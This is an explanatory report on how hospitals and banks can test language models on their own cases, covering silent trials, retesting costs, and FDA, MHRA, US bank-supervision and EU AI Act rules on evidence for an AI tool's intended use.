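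The bank sets stricter error limits where an error could do more harm. It allows invented content in at most 0.5% of payments and other high-stakes exchanges, and in at most 2% of answers to general questions. Customers must also confirm each payment. In the bank's logs, fewer than 1.5% of all exchanges contained invented content, mostly in answers to general questions. This overall rate does not show whether payments met the 0.5% limit. Even if all 2,000 test conversations had been about payments, the test could have established a rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence only if the model had made no more than four such errors.

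The ranking of the five models is weaker evidence. The developers were testing their own model, which they had trained for this work, partly on about 100,000 anonymised examples of customers' requests. They also report the comparison on a scale from 0 to 1, so readers can't tell how many errors each model made. The case for ILMU would be stronger if an outside firm had repeated the test on real conversations. According to AI Verify Foundation, Changi General Hospital in Singapore worked with an outside firm, Guardrails AI, in 2026 to test a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment guidelines.

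### Running the model in parallel

A model that passes a test on stored cases can still fail in daily work, where documents arrive late and uploads break. The next step is a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the model handles live cases but staff do not see or act on its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes this phase as critical but says it has received less attention than development or formal clinical trials. The review found that hospitals run silent trials in very different ways and that there are no clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

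Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, spent six months testing software that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the software made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions and stored it where clinicians could not see it. The predictions therefore could not influence the outcomes that the hospital used to check them. The same design can be used to test a language model, although this software was not one.

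Because a silent trial uses new cases, its estimate also avoids the bias that comes from choosing the model with the highest test score. If five models, each truly 80% accurate, take a 100-case test, the winner will score up to about 5 points too high on average because it was the luckiest.

Doctors make errors too, so existing practice is not always the right standard for comparison. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a model's choices with those of clinicians in 493 past admissions, and judged both against rules for antibiotic use that the researchers had fixed in advance. The model followed the rules more closely than the clinicians, but the researchers stress that this does not show patients would have done better. A silent trial also cannot show how staff will behave once they see the model's output. They may catch its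 errors or come to trust it too much, so the hospital needs a further stage in which staff use the model under supervision.

### Retesting, and whether it costs too much

Developers release new models every few months, so a careful test may be out of date before the hospital finishes it. Suppliers may also update a model already in use, and the hospital's prompts, documents and patients change as well. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore treats validation as ongoing, with repeat tests after changes and monitoring in between. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is little direct evidence of how organisations do this in practice.

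A new model usually doesn't need a 590-case test from scratch, which weakens the objection. Suppose two experts each spend 10 minutes on a case, the hospital has 20,000 cases a year, and each error takes 15 minutes to correct. Choosing a model that is 4 points less accurate then causes 800 extra errors a year, which take 200 hours to correct. The table compares three ways of choosing between A and B when their general scores are equal.

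| Local cases | Expert time | Chance of choosing the better model | Average saving in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 50% | – |
| 100 | 33 hours | 88% | 76 hours |
| 590 | 197 hours | over 99% | about 100 hours |

In this example, the 100-case test saves more than twice the time it takes, while the 590-case test takes more time than it saves in the first year. The smaller test would reach statistical significance at most about a fifth of the time, but a buyer who has to pick one of the two models can take the one that did better. Significance matters more when switching is expensive or when the buyer has to justify the choice to others. The calculation also leaves out serious errors, which can justify a far larger test. For a clinic with 1,000 cases a year, the extra errors would take only 10 hours to correct, so even a 100-case test would be too large unless those errors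 could harm someone.

Most of the expert time also goes into the first test. Once the answers exist, testing a new model costs little more than running it, as long as software can check the results. Retesting on open-ended work takes more expert time because experts have to read the new output, although a judge they have already checked can reduce the reading.

Results from earlier versions of a model also reduce the number of cases needed to test a new one. Suppose the current version has a combined estimate of 81%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and updates typically change local accuracy by about 4 points in either direction. The prediction for the next version is 81%, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. This is as precise as the general prediction in the earlier example, so another 100 cases would again reduce the standard deviation to about 3 points.

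The hospital should replace perhaps a fifth of the cases each time, because staff who keep adjusting prompts to the same test will eventually fit the system to that test. Replacing 118 of 590 cases would take about 39 hours of expert time. The new cases would also keep the test up to date with the hospital's patients and forms, which can change even when the model does not.

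## What regulators require before use in medicine and finance

Hospitals and banks that test a language model on their own cases are often not required to. Medical device rules require evidence about a product's intended use, and a high score on a general benchmark does not meet this requirement. But many language-model tools are not medical devices, and US bank supervisors have left generative AI out of their main guidance on testing models. For those uses, few specific rules prevent buyers from relying on general scores.

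### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless an exclusion applies. The maker's claims therefore largely determine what evidence the FDA requires. For example, a company that sells software for detecting strokes on brain scans has to show that the software can do this, which a score on a medical licensing exam would not show.

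The FDA's most detailed advice on AI is a draft that, according to the agency, covers the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI-enabled devices and lists what a maker should submit before selling one. *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that makers are mainly expected to validate performance and safety across representative populations, address bias early and watch for deterioration after the device goes on sale. An FDA agenda put the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. FDA guidance isn't binding, but a maker that doesn't follow it has to persuade the agency by other means.

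These expectations apply to the maker. A hospital buying an authorised device should ask for the statement of intended use, a description of the patients in the test data and the results for patients like its own. The FDA does not generally require the hospital to test the device, so a device can meet the rules and still perform badly with one hospital's scanners or note-taking habits. The FDA decides whether a device may be sold for a given use but does not rank it against every competitor, so hospitals still have to choose between rival products.

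### Decision support and general chatbots

Congress has excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart tracings. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* lists the other conditions: the software must work with medical information, support recommendations to health professionals, and let them review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

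That last condition is hard for language models to meet. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* advises developers to consider whether their training data are accessible enough to make a clinician's review possible. A tool that searches medical papers can show its sources, but its answer may still depend more on the model's training than on the papers it cites.

The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion on 6 January 2026. The agency will now ease enforcement for certain tools that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it keeps many existing policies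 and is not a fundamental shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the revised guidance never specifically mentions AI.

On the same day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports. The guidance explained how makers could show that software achieves its purpose in the target population during actual care. Device makers still need evidence, but they have lost one of the clearer descriptions of evidence from the intended use.

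The table applies the rules to four simplified cases. Real products can be harder to classify.

| Use | Likely position | Evidence the FDA expects from the maker |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor puts a drug question to a general chatbot that its developer does not offer for medical use | Not a device | None |
| A tool recommends treatments to doctors and lets them check the basis | Not a device if it meets every condition | None |
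| A tool diagnoses patients directly | Device, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals | Performance in the intended use |
| A tool looks for disease on X-rays | Device, because it analyses images | Performance in the intended use |

In the first two cases, the hospital may have only the evidence that it collects itself or that the supplier volunteers. The doctor might ask the same underlying model the same question in either case, or in a product that counts as a device, so the amount of evidence can depend more on the supplier's claims than on the model.

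The FDA may change its current approach. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) on devices that use generative AI, covering risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the paper's approach as "competency-based" in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Much would depend on how the FDA measured competence, because Kim and Yoon found that licensing-exam scores were a poor guide to how well models extract facts from clinical texts. A model could therefore pass a broad test of competence and still be a poor choice for that task.

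RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices capable of doing a doctor's job. The FDA's paper imposes no requirements for now.

### The British approach

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from a product's intended purpose. It said in 2023 that a general language model was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims for it, but that one adapted for or directed at medical purposes probably would be. The maker of a medical device needs clinical evidence for its intended purpose. A British hospital using a general chatbot, like an American one, therefore has no device file to consult.

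The MHRA is also reconsidering its rules. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that at a Boston conference in October 2026, British and American officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI.

### US bank supervision

*Guidance on Model Risk Management* was the main American text on testing banks' models for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it jointly in 2011, the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7 and the OCC as its own bulletin. The OCC (2011) wrote, "Banks are expected to validate their own use of vendor products." Banks were to obtain test results from the vendor, find out how well the data used to develop the model represented their own situation, and monitor the model against their own outcomes. A vendor's general test results alone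 would not have been enough.

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats validation of vendor models as important, but allows either the bank or an outside party to do it. Validation should generally come before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, sound practice is to tell users about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The guidance is expected to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets.

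A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional statistical model that a bank uses to estimate the risk of default, but not a general language model used for the same purpose, even though the language model's errors may be harder to predict.

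The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance is not enforceable. The agencies state that failing to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, although they may act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that generative tools remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, the agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

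In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for generative and agentic systems. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, following an executive order. It bases the level of control on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

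OCC examiners may look for evidence from the intended use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises steps the OCC suggests a bank "may" take, including assessing each use before deployment, checking whether data are representative, and monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves.

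State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

Regulators would expect a large bank using a conventional credit model to have a validation report, information about the vendor's data and a comparison of predictions with actual defaults. No federal text prescribes specific records for a language model that drafts credit memos. A careful bank would still record what the model is for, how it performed on the bank's own documents and who checks its output, since an examiner may ask.

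### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence from the intended use in both fields. For uses it classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting where that purpose requires it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, although the Act sets no minimum figure. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that was measured.

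Assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is a high-risk use, but detecting financial fraud is not. A tool that reviews loan agreements with companies would also fall outside the credit category, whatever the size of the loan. AI in medical devices is generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them days before many were due to begin, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

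| High-risk use | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Credit assessment of individuals | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review gives the new date for credit assessment, and Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the date for regulated products. The delay matters less to hospitals than to banks because EU device law already requires a clinical evaluation for a medical device's intended purpose.

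Once the requirements apply, a bank that buys a credit-scoring system will need the provider's instructions and accuracy figures, and will have to monitor the system in use. If the bank turns a general chatbot into a credit scorer, it can legally become the provider. It would then have to produce the evidence on data and accuracy itself, and the chatbot developer's benchmark scores would not be enough.

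### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose a hospital tests a tool in March, and in June the supplier replaces the general model inside it without changing the product's name. The hospital's test results are then for a model it no longer uses.

For devices, the FDA partly addresses this problem through predetermined change control plans. It finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*) and issued it again in August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). In a plan, the maker tells the FDA in advance what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what could go wrong. Changes that stay within an authorised plan need no new marketing submission (Fox, *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*).

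Planning for updates works well when the device maker controls the model. A maker that uses another company's general model over the internet cannot plan for an update it doesn't know about, so it needs a fixed version or a contract that guarantees notice. If the device rules don't cover a tool, the FDA gives the hospital using it no right to notice of updates.

Banks have a similar problem. The OCC's framework suggests that banks reassess a use after a material change and adapt validation when they rely on continuously updated outside models, but a bank can't reassess after a change it doesn't know about. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must already keep documentation up to date for companies that build on them. This helps those companies find out what changed, but does not guarantee them time to test the new version before the old one is withdrawn.

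A buyer can fill much of the gap by contract. It can ask for a fixed version of the model, advance notice of changes, and access to the old version while it reruns its own test. Large hospitals and banks may get these terms, but a small clinic probably has to accept the standard service and check regularly for changes in the output.

### Whether such rules are needed

One argument for binding rules is that a bank saves money by skipping testing, while borrowers may suffer from its errors without ever learning that a model was involved. State attorneys general have warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system, and they want Congress to take the opposite approach to federal agencies, which have left agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Supervisors are also worried, and *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability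 Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who describe growing efforts to contain the risks.

Industry groups mostly object to unclear or badly designed rules rather than to testing itself. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) argued that clarifying the old model-risk guidance would reduce barriers to AI adoption, but also called that guidance an effective foundation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. The Chamber also warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use some of their existing tools to make sure AI systems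 operate safely.

Delay does harm when AI systems can already diagnose difficult simulated cases better than physicians working alone. Suppose a new tool has a 90% chance of preventing 10 serious errors a month and a 10% chance of causing 40 a month, and that without a test nobody would notice the harm for two years. Using it immediately prevents an average of 24 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40) = 120 errors over two years. A three-month test that reliably stops the harmful version raises the average to 21 × 0.9 × 10 = 189. If the test and approval take a year, the average falls to 108, fewer than with no test.

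With these invented numbers, testing is worthwhile if it takes less than about 10.7 months. The justifiable wait would be much shorter for a tool whose errors are easy to notice and reverse, and longer for one that could do more harm. This favours requiring evidence from the intended use where errors are serious and hard to spot, and keeping the process quick enough that the evidence still describes a model on sale.
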